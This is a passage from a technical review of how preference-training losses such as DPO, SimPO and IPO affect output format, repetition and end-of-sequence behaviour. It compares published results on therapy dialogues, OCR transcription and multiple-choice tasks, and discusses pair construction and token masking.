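$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

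If the samples come from the new model at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, this estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another and the quantity DPO was derived to limit. Good changes in behaviour also raise it. A more serious problem is that it can miss loops. Cardoso and colleagues explain that a phrase becomes more probable each time a model repeats it, so the earlier model may assign a high probability to the fiftieth repetition, and an endless loop can have a high average log-probability per token.

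### DPO and SimPO on therapy dialogue

Lai and colleagues applied several of these tests to models that play the therapist in dialogues with autistic children. They wanted to stop the models from praising wrong answers or following the child off topic. They first ran SFT on 7,935 Chinese dialogues, then preference training on 912 pairs of very short replies. The chosen replies averaged 16 characters and the rejected ones 13. The preference training was light, with fewer than 90 updates over three passes through the data at a batch size of 32. DPO's $\beta$ was 0.08, close to the usual 0.1.

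The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, on 182 test prompts built to provoke the fault and on 1,989 turns from real dialogues.

| Model | Mean tokens, test prompts | 30 tokens or more, test prompts | Four-gram repetition, test prompts | 30 tokens or more, real dialogues | Four-gram repetition, real dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 26.84 | 32.97% | 0.82% | 22.93% | 0.31% |
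| SFT | 9.54 | 2.20% | 0.98% | 2.36% | 0.58% |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.76 | 10.44% | 4.13% | 13.52% | 4.34% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 7.94 | 1.10% | 0.36% | 1.61% | 0.31% |

The share of long answers on the 182 prompts rose from 2.20% to 10.44%, or from 4 answers to 19. Such small counts would be weak evidence by themselves, but long answers also increased in the real dialogues, from about 47 turns to 269.

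Longer answers alone don't prove that DPO damaged the model. The model wrote even longer answers before SFT, with little repetition, so DPO might simply have undone some of the brevity that SFT taught. That wouldn't explain the repetition, which is several times higher than at either earlier stage. In one example, a child claims that excavators have wings. The SFT model agrees, while the DPO model corrects the child and then asks "What type of machine is it?" over and over.

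At the end of the reference replies, the DPO model also gave EOS a substantially lower probability than the SFT model did. Lai and colleagues then let each model continue for 16 tokens, always choosing the most likely token, and recorded the EOS probability at every step. The DPO model's median stayed below the SFT model's, and its EOS probability never rose above 0.3 in more cases than the SFT model's. These extra measurements make the result more convincing, because a low EOS probability at the reference ending alone might only mean that another sentence would have been reasonable there.

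The reference replies in the real dialogues also became less likely. Their negative log-likelihood rose from 2.25 after SFT to 2.71 after DPO, but only to 2.28 after SimPO. If these are averages per token, as is usual, a typical token lost a little over a third of its probability under DPO. But negative log-likelihood doesn't reliably indicate repetition. OTPO, a variant of DPO that weights tokens differently, raised it to 3.55 with only 1.93% repetition.

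### What the comparison says about cause

All these models started from the same SFT model and trained on the same pairs with the same settings, so the choice of loss probably explains most of the difference between DPO and SimPO. The experiment also shows that ordinary DPO can cause repetition within a short training run. It doesn't establish that over-penalising the rejected replies caused the repetition, because none of these measurements tracks how far the probability of those replies fell.

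SimPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses, so its clean result is evidence that such a penalty doesn't always damage the output. CPO, ORPO and SPPO, which penalise rejected responses too, gave repetition rates between 0.26% and 0.87% on the test prompts. CPO and ORPO include a supervised term on the chosen response, which may have protected the output. SimPO has no such term, but its loss differs from DPO's in several ways, and the table doesn't show which of them mattered.

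The comparison is weaker still because Lai and colleagues used the same $\beta$ of 0.08 for every method, although SimPO normally needs values about 25 to 30 times higher. A small $\beta$ shrinks SimPO's gradient, but common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and would undo part of that. SimPO still raised the share of replies free of the unwanted agreement from 58% to 77%, as judged by GPT-4.1, while DPO raised it to 87%. SimPO may have avoided the damage partly because it changed the model less.

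Another possible explanation for DPO's long replies is that the model learned that longer is better, since the chosen replies were about a quarter longer than the rejected ones. This would explain extra sentences more easily than the same sentence repeated many times. The repetition doesn't seem to have required a high overlap between the two replies. When Lai and colleagues rebuilt the pairs without asking for minimal edits, the average similarity fell from 37% to 22%, yet DPO's repetition was 4.57%, slightly higher than before.

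One variant suggests that the pushes on shared tokens affect repetition. It halved the upward push on those tokens in the chosen reply and left the rejected reply's penalty unchanged, and repetition reached 5.28%. However, it also doubled the push on the words that differed, which may also have affected the result.

SimPO's good result didn't carry over to a different task either. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. The parse rate was 87.69% for SimPO and 96.54% for DPO. GPT-4o matched the outputs to option letters and could ignore differences in wording, so this test is probably more lenient than a strict parser. Lai and colleagues give no parse rate for the model before training, so the SimPO-trained model may have lost the format or may never have learned it.

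### When the EOS token itself gets pushed down

In the therapy dialogues, weaker EOS and more repetition appeared together, and either could have followed from some other change. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, accidentally came closer to a direct test. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct further on synthetic text about 265 long articles, then used preference training to try to improve its answers to questions about them. The chosen responses were prepared correct answers, and the rejected ones were the model's own. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. Their method, SD-DPO, reverses those pairs, so that training raises the probability of the model's correct answer and lowers that of the prepared one.

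Every chosen answer ended with a line such as "Answer: C." and then EOS. In preliminary runs with reversed pairs, the model lost the ability to stop, and most outputs repeated a sentence up to the length limit. When Yamamoto and Kawahara left the EOS token out of the loss for both responses, the general collapse disappeared, though some answers still failed to stop. Because they changed the loss for only one token, this is good evidence that penalising EOS can cause endless output.

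Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the collapse to reversing two thirds of the pairs, which lowered the probability of EOS on most of the data. That explanation can't be complete. SD-DPO gives the reversed pairs a lower weight so that the two groups balance. If the preliminary runs used the same weights, the total upward and downward pressure on the chosen answers was equal at the start, and an imbalance must then have developed during training. They did not see this collapse when they trained on the same data with ordinary DPO, which never reverses a pair.

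### Format retention by loss function

The comparison covered several losses on 4,609 multiple-choice questions, with eight answers sampled for each. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer line. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, KTO uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs, and SamPO is DPO computed on an equal number of tokens from each response. An answer is valid if a program can extract the chosen option from it. A dash means that no figure was reported.

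| Model | Mean words | Median words | Valid answers | Over 1,000 words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28 | 11 | 95.4% | 0.1% | 56.21% |
| DPO, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 15 | 5 | 97.1% | 0.4% | 54.64% |
| DPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 223 | 35 | 63.9% | – | 47.01% |
| IPO | 19 | 7 | 54.8% | – | 45.98% |
| KTO | 2 | 2 | 100.0% | – | 54.47% |
| SamPO | 2 | 2 | 99.6% | 0.0% | 57.32% |
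| SD-DPO, halfway | 200 | 140 | 93.1% | 2.8% | 59.17% |
| SD-DPO, end of training | 382 | 150 | 93.4% | 14.0% | 57.98% |

KTO and SamPO have the best format scores, but their typical output is just the answer line, with none of the reasoning that the prompt asked for. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. SamPO answered more questions correctly than the starting model, but its outputs would be useless to someone who needs to check the reasoning.

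The model already tended to skip its reasoning before preference training, with a median of 11 words, and DPO at the lower learning rate cut this to 5. The chosen answers for multiple-choice questions averaged 61 words and included reasons, while the rejected answers averaged 135 words. Yamamoto and Kawahara explain that lowering the probability of long, correct answers also makes the model less likely to give reasons. DPO therefore moved the model away from the rejected answers but also further from the chosen ones.

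Doubling DPO's learning rate turned short, valid answers into long ones, more than a third of which were invalid. The mean length is over six times the median, which suggests that a minority of outputs were very long. Elsewhere, Yamamoto and Kawahara report that 59–84% of outputs were valid for DPO on the unfiltered data. That range presumably describes checkpoints at the higher learning rate, since the run at the lower rate ended at 97.1%.

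SD-DPO failed in the opposite direction. Between the halfway point and the end of training, the share of answers over 1,000 words grew fivefold, but the share of valid answers hardly changed because the runaway answers usually gave the option early (at the median, 6% of the way through the text) and then continued. One repeated the same sentence 23 times. Of the answers that hit the limit, 79.8% were still valid, compared with 95.6% of the others, and those valid answers were less often correct than the other valid answers.

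On a second task, which asked about facts that change over time, 18.4% of SD-DPO's answers exceeded 1,000 words. In 300 of them, 95% of the sentences repeated one or two sentences. A team that checked only correctness would have missed the repetition, because a judging model still marked 98.8% of the long answers correct.

The accuracy column also hides format failures. It covers only answers from which the program could extract an option, so IPO's 45.98% excludes the 45% of its answers that were invalid. If the failures were spread evenly over the questions, only about 25% of IPO's answers would be both valid and correct, compared with about 54% of the starting model's.

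### Direct measurements of structured output

Counts of valid JSON before and after preference training are hard to find, and none of the work discussed here reports them for tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to operate other software. The closest evidence comes from studies that measured something similar to validity.

Cardoso and colleagues trained five models to transcribe scanned pages into JSON with separate fields for header, main text, footer and margin. After SFT they ran DPO on 49,170 pairs and deliberately kept looping outputs among the rejected responses. They tested on 496 pages, so their percentages correspond to these counts:

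| Model | Looping outputs after SFT | Looping outputs after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 (1.01%) | 2 (0.40%) |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 (1.61%) | 1 (0.20%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 (1.61%) | 5 (1.01%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 (3.23%) | 7 (1.41%) |
| gemma-3-4b | 80 (16.13%) | 20 (4.03%) |

Several of these drops are too small to mean much alone, but all five go the same way, and the total falls from 117 to 35. DPO can therefore reduce the fault it caused in the therapy dialogues, at least when the rejected responses contain that fault. The earlier stages matter again for the Qwen 3B model, which looped on 0.60% of pages before any fine-tuning. Its rate of 1.41% after DPO is better than after SFT but still worse than the original model's. Its transcription score also fell, from 0.819 to 0.793. These results cover only looping and transcription quality, and a transcription can end properly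 but still contain broken JSON.

*TAB-PO* compares losses on extracting information as JSON. It reports F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. On PV-Miner, a set of messages between patients and clinicians, IPO cut the F1 for the main labels from 79.10 to 12.75 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.69 to 8.52 in Llama-3.3-70B. DPO changed the same scores by less than half a point. On SciERC, a set of scientific abstracts, IPO stayed close to the SFT models. F1 treats an unreadable object and a readable object full of wrong labels alike, so the drop to 8.52 suggests a breakdown of the output but doesn't establish one. IPO also had the lowest share of valid answers in Yamamoto and Kawahara's comparison, so a loss with a finite target doesn't necessarily preserve the format.

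Other projects used preference training to target formatting directly. *MeXtract* (2025), which describes a system for extracting metadata from scientific papers, created rejected examples by removing commas from valid JSON, changing its quotation marks or converting it to Markdown. It used 939 pairs for training and 235 for validation. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, describes a separate round of DPO to recover lost formatting, with a loss that covers only the formatting parts of each response. The natural way to judge either method is to compare the share of outputs that parse before and after training.

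### How many outputs to test

Serious format faults can be rare, and a small test will miss them. Suppose that 1% of the SFT model's outputs fail to parse and that a rise to 3% would be unacceptable. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (the power of the test) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For two independent sets of outputs with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed from each model is approximately

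$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0099 + 0.0291)}{0.02^2} \approx 764$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 768, so about 770 outputs per model are enough. A sample of that size should contain roughly 8 failures before training and 23 after. With so few failures, the normal distribution is a rough guide, and a standard correction raises the required sample to about 865 outputs per model.

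| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Outputs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,930 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,310 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |

The therapy study's test set had 182 outputs per model, which would give about a 28% chance of detecting a rise in malformed outputs from 1% to 3%. The 496 pages in the transcription study would give about a 61% chance. Finding no significant difference in a test of either size is therefore weak evidence that faults this rare have not increased.

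Running both models on the same prompts allows a more sensitive comparison with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where exactly one model fails. Suppose that out of 770 prompts, both models fail on 3, only the SFT model fails on 5, and only the preference-trained model fails on 20. If preference training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

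Several samples from one prompt don't count as independent outputs, because a model that breaks the format once on a prompt is likely to do so again, so it is better to add prompts than samples. Even a very large test compares only two particular trained models. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained their main configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and accuracy at the best checkpoint ranged from 56.57% to 59.91%. Determining whether a loss function causes malformed output therefore requires repeating the training as well as the test.

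## Choosing the preference pairs

A team that finds malformed output can change the loss or the training settings, but it is worth checking the preference pairs first. The pairs determine which tokens training makes less likely, and the team can read, score and repair them before training.

### Pairs with similar hidden states

Razin and colleagues derived a score that ranks pairs by how much they lower the chosen response's probability. It uses the hidden states, from which the last layer computes its logits. Add up the hidden states at every position of the chosen response to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_l$. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

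$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The formula resembles the condition for gradient entanglement but uses hidden states instead of gradients, so computing it requires only one pass of the data through the model and no training.

Suppose each sum has only two numbers and $H_w = (3, 0)$. A rejected response with $H_l = (1, 4)$, which points in a different direction from $H_w$, scores $3 - 9 = -6$. A rejected response identical to the chosen one scores 0. A longer one with $H_l = (6, 1)$, which points in almost the same direction as $H_w$, scores $18 - 9 = 9$. In the theory behind the score, a positive value adds a downward push on the chosen response's probability, and a negative value adds an upward push.

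Each additional token in the rejected response tends to raise the score, because the hidden states of different responses nearly always have positive inner products. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large collection of chat preferences, over 99% of these products were positive. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often the longer one.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ran DPO separately on five groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. Chosen responses gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost it in the high-scoring ones, with larger losses at higher scores. The groups came out in the same order for every model.

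The score also helped to explain why DPO had made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. In over 70% of the pairs in that experiment, both responses were refusals, and such pairs tended to score high. Razin and colleagues then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, using a version of the score corrected for length. Refusals rose instead of falling, and by more than when a supervised term was added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. The drawback of filtering this strictly is that it discards at least 85% of the data.

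CHES has a further weakness for structured output. The exact expression multiplies each product of hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to one. But a closing brace with probability 0.99 contributes almost no gradient in training, while its hidden state counts in full towards the score. CHES can rank pairs by their risk of likelihood displacement, but nobody has shown that it predicts which pairs will make the model produce invalid JSON.

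### Pairs that differ by a small edit

A simpler measure of similarity is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Smaug*, which introduced the DPO-Positive loss, that pairs with a small edit distance cause likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, grouping the pairs by edit distance instead of CHES. The chosen responses gained probability in almost every group, and the few losses were minor. This doesn't rule out a problem with near-copies, because UltraFeedback's responses were written separately and even the most similar pairs may differ a good deal.

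There is also a good argument for making the two answers in a pair as similar as possible. If the chosen answer is correct but also longer, politer and laid out differently, DPO rewards all four differences. Training can only use the fault to tell the answers apart when they are otherwise the same.

Lai and colleagues built their therapy pairs on this principle. They had a language model continue real dialogue histories with replies from the child likely to provoke unwanted agreement. Their own therapist model then answered. If its answer showed this fault, it became the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 rewrote it with as few changes as possible to make the chosen one. If the answer was good, it became the chosen response, and GPT-4.1 wrote a faulty counterpart. Every pair therefore included a response the therapist model had written itself. An expert removed about 9% of the pairs.

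They also built a second set without asking for minimal changes, and trained on both sets with five methods. One of these, ConfPO, trains only on tokens the model predicts with low confidence. Another, their own TD-DPO, gives more weight to the words that differ. The table shows how many of the 182 test replies GPT-4.1 judged to be free of unwanted agreement.

| Method | Minimal edits | No such request | Difference |
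|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 158 | 153 | 5 |
| SimPO | 141 | 138 | 3 |
| ConfPO | 128 | 122 | 6 |
| OTPO | 164 | 162 | 2 |
| TD-DPO | 168 | 160 | 8 |

Minimal edits did better in all five comparisons, but only by 1.1 to 4.4 percentage points. The comparisons share training data and test prompts, so they aren't independent.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different outcomes. Razin and colleagues measured the probability of the chosen response, while Lai and colleagues counted how often a model avoided one fault. DPO on the therapy pairs made the fault rarer but also lowered the probability of the reference replies.

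Edit distance and CHES score also measure different things. "No" and "Never" share little text, but training on them caused severe displacement. Two JSON objects that differ in one digit have nearly equal sums of hidden states, so their CHES score is close to zero. Many pairs with a long rejected response score higher. The length-corrected score would probably rank near-copies high, as it did pairs in which both responses were refusals.

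For formatting, the position of the edit matters more than its size. The opposing updates to shared tokens cancel before the first difference but not after it. An edit in the last field of a JSON object therefore leaves only the closing brace and the EOS token exposed to uncancelled updates, whereas an edit in the first field exposes all the punctuation that follows. Small edits are a reasonable choice for a fault in one place, provided the team also tracks the chosen response's log-probability during training. Neither group tested whether small edits change the share of outputs that parse.

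### Responses from the model and from elsewhere

The responses in a pair can come from the model being trained (on-policy data) or from people and other models (off-policy data). Ren and Sutherland argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that off-policy responses make the squeezing effect worse because the model tends to assign them low probability.

Penalising a token that the current model would almost never write, such as one with a probability of 0.001, prevents hardly any errors, though it still shifts probability among the other tokens. Penalising a wrong token that the model writes 40% of the time removes an error that users would see.

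Penalising a rare answer has some use, because the effect spreads to similar answers. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, ChatGPT's rephrasings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than its rephrasings of the chosen ones, although neither appeared in training. But this also shows that the penalty can lower the probability of text that nobody rated.

Samples from the current model behave differently for a simple mathematical reason. If the rejected token $y$ is a random draw from the model's own probabilities $p$, its average gradient is

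$$\sum_y p_y \nabla \log p_y = \sum_y \nabla p_y = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Training pushes common tokens down often but weakly, and rare tokens seldom but strongly, so on average the downward pushes cancel.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what remains when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples at every step. For small $\beta$, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

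$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen responses and KL is the divergence from the reference model. DPO has then become supervised training with a mild pull back towards the starting point. Their experiment agrees. On UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in this way scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chat answers, and 74.5 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Supervised training on the same chosen responses gave 35.8 and 74.1.

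Most projects don't meet the conditions of this result. They sample several answers once, before training, and label the worst one as rejected. Choosing the worst answer brings back a net push against whatever the rater disliked and anything that tends to accompany it. The stored samples also become off-policy as the model changes.

Sampling from the model doesn't guarantee that displacement will be avoided either. Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs of their own samples, and the models refused less because the two samples were often similar. When they used human-labelled responses from a varied set of models, the chosen responses gained probability. A team that samples from its own model should therefore look for pairs whose answers differ in quality. It should also check whether the rejected answers are wrong, since about two thirds of them were correct in the data for Style-Debiased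 DPO.

A moderate mixture may be enough for some of the benefit. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the current model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, while IFEval barely changed, from 76.9 to 76.7. With weaker chosen responses, the AlpacaEval gain was only about two points.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, also lowers the probability of some of a model's own samples. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If seven of eight answers are right, with reward 1, and one is wrong, with reward 0, each right answer gets a weight of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. Correctly placed brackets in the wrong answer also get −2.65, so on-policy sampling does not settle which tokens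 to penalise. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren describes a related problem in GRPO, which he calls lazy likelihood displacement, and identifies tokens in the below-average answers that training should not penalise.

### Supervised training on both responses

If penalising rare responses causes the damage, one remedy is to make them more probable first. Ren and Sutherland did this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before ordinary DPO. Making a rare rejected token more probable usually lowers the threshold above which other tokens gain probability, so the probability DPO takes from the rejected token is spread over more of them.

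Ren and Sutherland compared two models that had each had two epochs of SFT, one on the chosen responses only, as is usual, and the other on both the chosen and rejected responses. They then gave both models identical DPO training and had ChatGPT and Claude 3 judge their answers. Before DPO, the model trained on both kinds of response won 47% of comparisons with either judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. Two epochs later, its win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%. During DPO, the other responses they tracked lost probability more slowly in this model than in the usual procedure, and the most likely tokens gained probability more slowly.

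Mouiche and Bahi tested the method again in 2026, on the small Pythia-410M model and the Anthropic-HH dataset, both of which Ren and Sutherland had also used. The changes, in nats relative to the SFT model, were:

| Responses | Ordinary DPO | SFT on both, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 | −12.20 |
| Rejected | −26.35 | −23.26 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 | −20.27 |

The chosen responses fell as far as before. The unrelated ones fell noticeably less, which agrees with the original finding. Rejected responses also fell less in the three other models that Mouiche and Bahi tried, though the difference was small for Qwen1.5-7B (−9.35 instead of −10.45). The method thus appears to reduce the side effects on other text, but understandably it doesn't stop displacement, since the DPO loss is unchanged and still depends only on the margin.

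SFT on a rejected response also teaches the model that response's formatting. If the response contains loops or unclosed brackets, the model first learns to write them and then depends on DPO to unlearn them. Using only rejected responses that parse and end properly would be safer, although neither paper tested this.

### The quality of the chosen response

A rejected response shows a model what to avoid but not what to write instead, which suggests that the chosen response should matter more. To test this, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort several responses to each prompt into five quality levels, then built DPO datasets from different combinations. They used about 4,600 prompts from the Open Assistant 2 conversation dataset and 41,600 from UltraFeedback. Each score is the average of three runs.

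| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2, Open Assistant | IFEval, Open Assistant | AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback | IFEval, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 74.3 | 12.7 | 74.3 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 66.5 | 25.8 | 76.5 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 70.4 | 26.7 | 75.8 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 70.2 | 30.9 | 77.0 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 72.3 | 36.5 | 77.4 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 72.1 | 33.6 | 76.0 |

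Raising the quality of the chosen responses increased the AlpacaEval score at every step, while replacing the worst rejected responses with high-quality ones lowered it by only one to three points. In a further experiment, keeping the chosen responses identical and swapping the rejected ones to widen the quality gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

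IFEval is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of formatting, since many of its instructions concern form, but its results are less clear-cut. Every Open Assistant dataset in the table lowered the score, even the one with the best chosen responses, though poor chosen responses lowered it much further. On UltraFeedback, the score was hardly related to response quality.

None of the benchmarks measures broken outputs, and a reward model built for chat may well score a friendly explanation above a bare JSON object. A team that needs structured output should therefore discard candidates for the chosen response that have an invalid format before ranking the rest by quality. The rejected responses can also matter, because transcription models looped less after DPO on pairs that deliberately included looping outputs.

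### Repairing an accidental difference in format

Suppose a prompt asks for Oslo's population as a JSON object and nothing else. A rater chooses a chat model's answer because its figure is right, and rejects the answer from the model in training.

| Version | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | `Here you go: {"city": "Oslo", "population": 700000}` | `{"city": "Oslo", "population": 600000}` |
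| Repaired | `{"city": "Oslo", "population": 700000}` | `{"city": "Oslo", "population": 600000}` |

In the original pair, the chosen response starts with `Here` and the rejected one with `{`, after the same prompt. DPO raises the logit of `Here` and lowers that of `{` in the context where the finished model has to open an object. The rater wanted a correct figure, but training on this pair also rewards the formatting fault that makes the program report an error.

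Even a slight imbalance of this kind across a dataset can have a large effect. Pan and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{q_w(y \mid x)}{q_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the probabilities of finding $y$ on the chosen and the rejected side. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10. Say that 60% of the chosen answers and 50% of the rejected ones open with a friendly sentence, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The odds of such a sentence are 1.5 on one side and 1 on the other, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 58. A reference model that wrote the sentence 10% of the time would end up writing it about 86% of the time. Real training normally stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

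The fix is to extract the object from the chosen answer, write both objects with the same program so that spacing and field order match, and check that both parse. The answers then differ in one digit. The wrong number also needs as many digits as the correct one. If the wrong number were `70000`, a tokeniser that splits numbers into digits would put the rejected answer's closing brace where the chosen answer has its last zero, and DPO would penalise the brace directly.

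Before training, the team should tally opening sentences, code fences, response lengths and final EOS tokens separately for the chosen and rejected responses across the whole dataset. EOS is easy to overlook because it is invisible in the text. If a script cut long chosen answers off at a length limit, they have no EOS token, while the shorter rejected answers do. Training on these pairs lowers the probability of EOS in the rejected answer without raising it in the chosen one, so the team has to generate the chosen answer again or drop the pair.

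## Choosing which tokens are penalised

Repairing the pairs removes accidental differences in format, but DPO still penalises every token of the rejected response, including its correct punctuation. Developers can change this by giving each token its own weight in the loss. A weight of zero, known as a mask, removes the token from the loss.

### One pair, token by token

In the repaired pair about Oslo, both answers are JSON objects and only the first digit of the population differs. The invented figures below show how each token contributes to the DPO margin, which is the chosen response's total change in log-probability minus the rejected one's.

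| Token | Change in chosen (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the number | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| `7` or `6` | +0.40 | −1.60 | 2.00 |
| `00000` | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| `}` | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0.40 |
| EOS | −0.10 | −0.70 | 0.60 |
| Total | −0.07 | −3.10 | 3.03 |

The shared opening contributes nothing to the loss. Both responses have the same tokens there, after the same text, so their probabilities are identical and cancel in the subtraction, as do their gradients. However, updates from other tokens can still lower the opening's probability through shared parameters. Its log-probability could fall by 30 nats instead of 0.30 without changing the loss.

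The closing brace and the EOS token are also the same in both responses, but they follow different numbers, so the model computes separate probabilities for them. In this example they account for a third of the margin, although neither is an error. The loss falls as the model becomes less likely to produce them after the wrong population, but this also makes it somewhat less likely to produce them after the right one.

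A token in the shared opening can have a weight of $a$ in the chosen response and $b$ in the rejected one. If its log-probability changes by $d$, the margin changes by $(a - b)\,d$. In DPO both weights are one, so the margin stays the same. SimPO divides by length, so $a = \beta/|y_w|$ and $b = \beta/|y_l|$, and the changes cancel only if the responses have the same number of tokens.

Suppose the chosen object has an extra field and is 20 tokens long, while the rejected one has 16. With $\beta = 2$, the net weight on the shared opening is $0.100 - 0.125 = -0.025$. SimPO therefore pushes the opening's probability down, with a quarter of the weight it gives to a token that appears only in the chosen response. If the chosen response is shorter, SimPO pushes that probability up. Pairs with a longer chosen response can easily be the majority in a dataset. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating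 on RLHF methodology*, found that the better response was longer in 56% to 78% of their pairs, depending on the type of task.

This push is weak for a token the model is almost certain of, because it also scales with $1-p$. The chosen replies in the therapy dialogues were longer on average too, yet SimPO produced much less repetition there than DPO did. Imperfect cancellation in the opening is evidently not enough to cause loops.

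### Leaving headers and endings out of the loss

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) describes a chat format with special header tokens, which give the source and destination of each message, and termination tokens, which mark the end of a turn. Meta's developers masked both kinds out of the DPO loss, in chosen and rejected responses alike, after observing that including them could lead to "tail repetition or abruptly generating termination tokens".

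They hypothesise that the cause is tokens that occur in both responses, which DPO trains the model to make more and less probable at the same time. The arithmetic above shows that these pushes cancel on a header directly after the prompt, but usually not on a termination token. If the termination token is more probable after the chosen text than after the rejected text, the net push on it tends to be downward, which would favour answers that run on and repeat. If it is less probable there, the net push tends to be upward, so the same mechanism could also produce abrupt stops.

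*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no figures for either fault and doesn't compare runs with and without the mask. Its recipe also included a supervised term on the chosen responses, so we can't tell from the final models' success how much the mask contributed. Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment is better evidence for such a mask, because they changed the loss only for the EOS token.

Masking also removes useful training signal when the rejected response ends incorrectly. Suppose a rejected object stops after the population, without its closing brace, and the chosen one includes the brace. The only wrong token in the rejected response is EOS, which comes one position too early. Ordinary DPO would push the probability of the brace up and that of EOS down in the same context, which is what the model needs to learn. With EOS masked, only the upward push on the brace remains. A team should therefore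 check that the endings of both responses are correct before masking them.

Not all later training recipes have followed Meta's. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) describes masking the prompt, but its examples of weighted rejected responses include the end-of-text token.

### Training on the format alone

The developers of the Ling models used the opposite mask. *Every FLOP Counts* explains that during DPO they noticed problems with the clarity and structure of the answers, especially when a prompt gave formatting instructions. They added a round of DPO on pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting, and masked everything except the formatting.

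The mask was necessary even though the reasoning was identical. Without it, DPO would have penalised correct reasoning wherever it followed a formatting fault.

The scores below come from benchmarks with specific formatting requirements. The first consists of exam questions, and most of the others test mathematics.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | DPO, then format round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 64.78 | 65.76 | 67.67 |
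| CMATH | 94.72 | 95.26 | 95.63 |
| MATH | 78.98 | 80.16 | 80.62 |
| CN Middle School 24 | 59.41 | 70.30 | 73.27 |
| GaoKao | 51.65 | 57.14 | 63.74 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.30 | 43.41 | 44.89 |
| Minerva Math | 40.81 | 40.07 | 41.18 |

The format round raised all seven scores, by 2.1 points on average. The largest gain, 6.6 points on GaoKao, may be only six more correct answers, since all three GaoKao scores are consistent with a test of 91 questions. Ordinary DPO had lowered only two scores, each by less than a point, so the table isn't evidence that it had ruined the format. The scores also measure how many answers were correct, not how many were well formed. But because the loss covered only formatting, better formatting is the most likely reason for the gains.

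Both projects kept the tokens that their preference pairs were meant to train in the loss. Meta's pairs compared answers of different quality, so its developers masked the chat markers, whereas the Ling developers masked the reasoning because their pairs compared formats.

### Weighting edited and shared tokens

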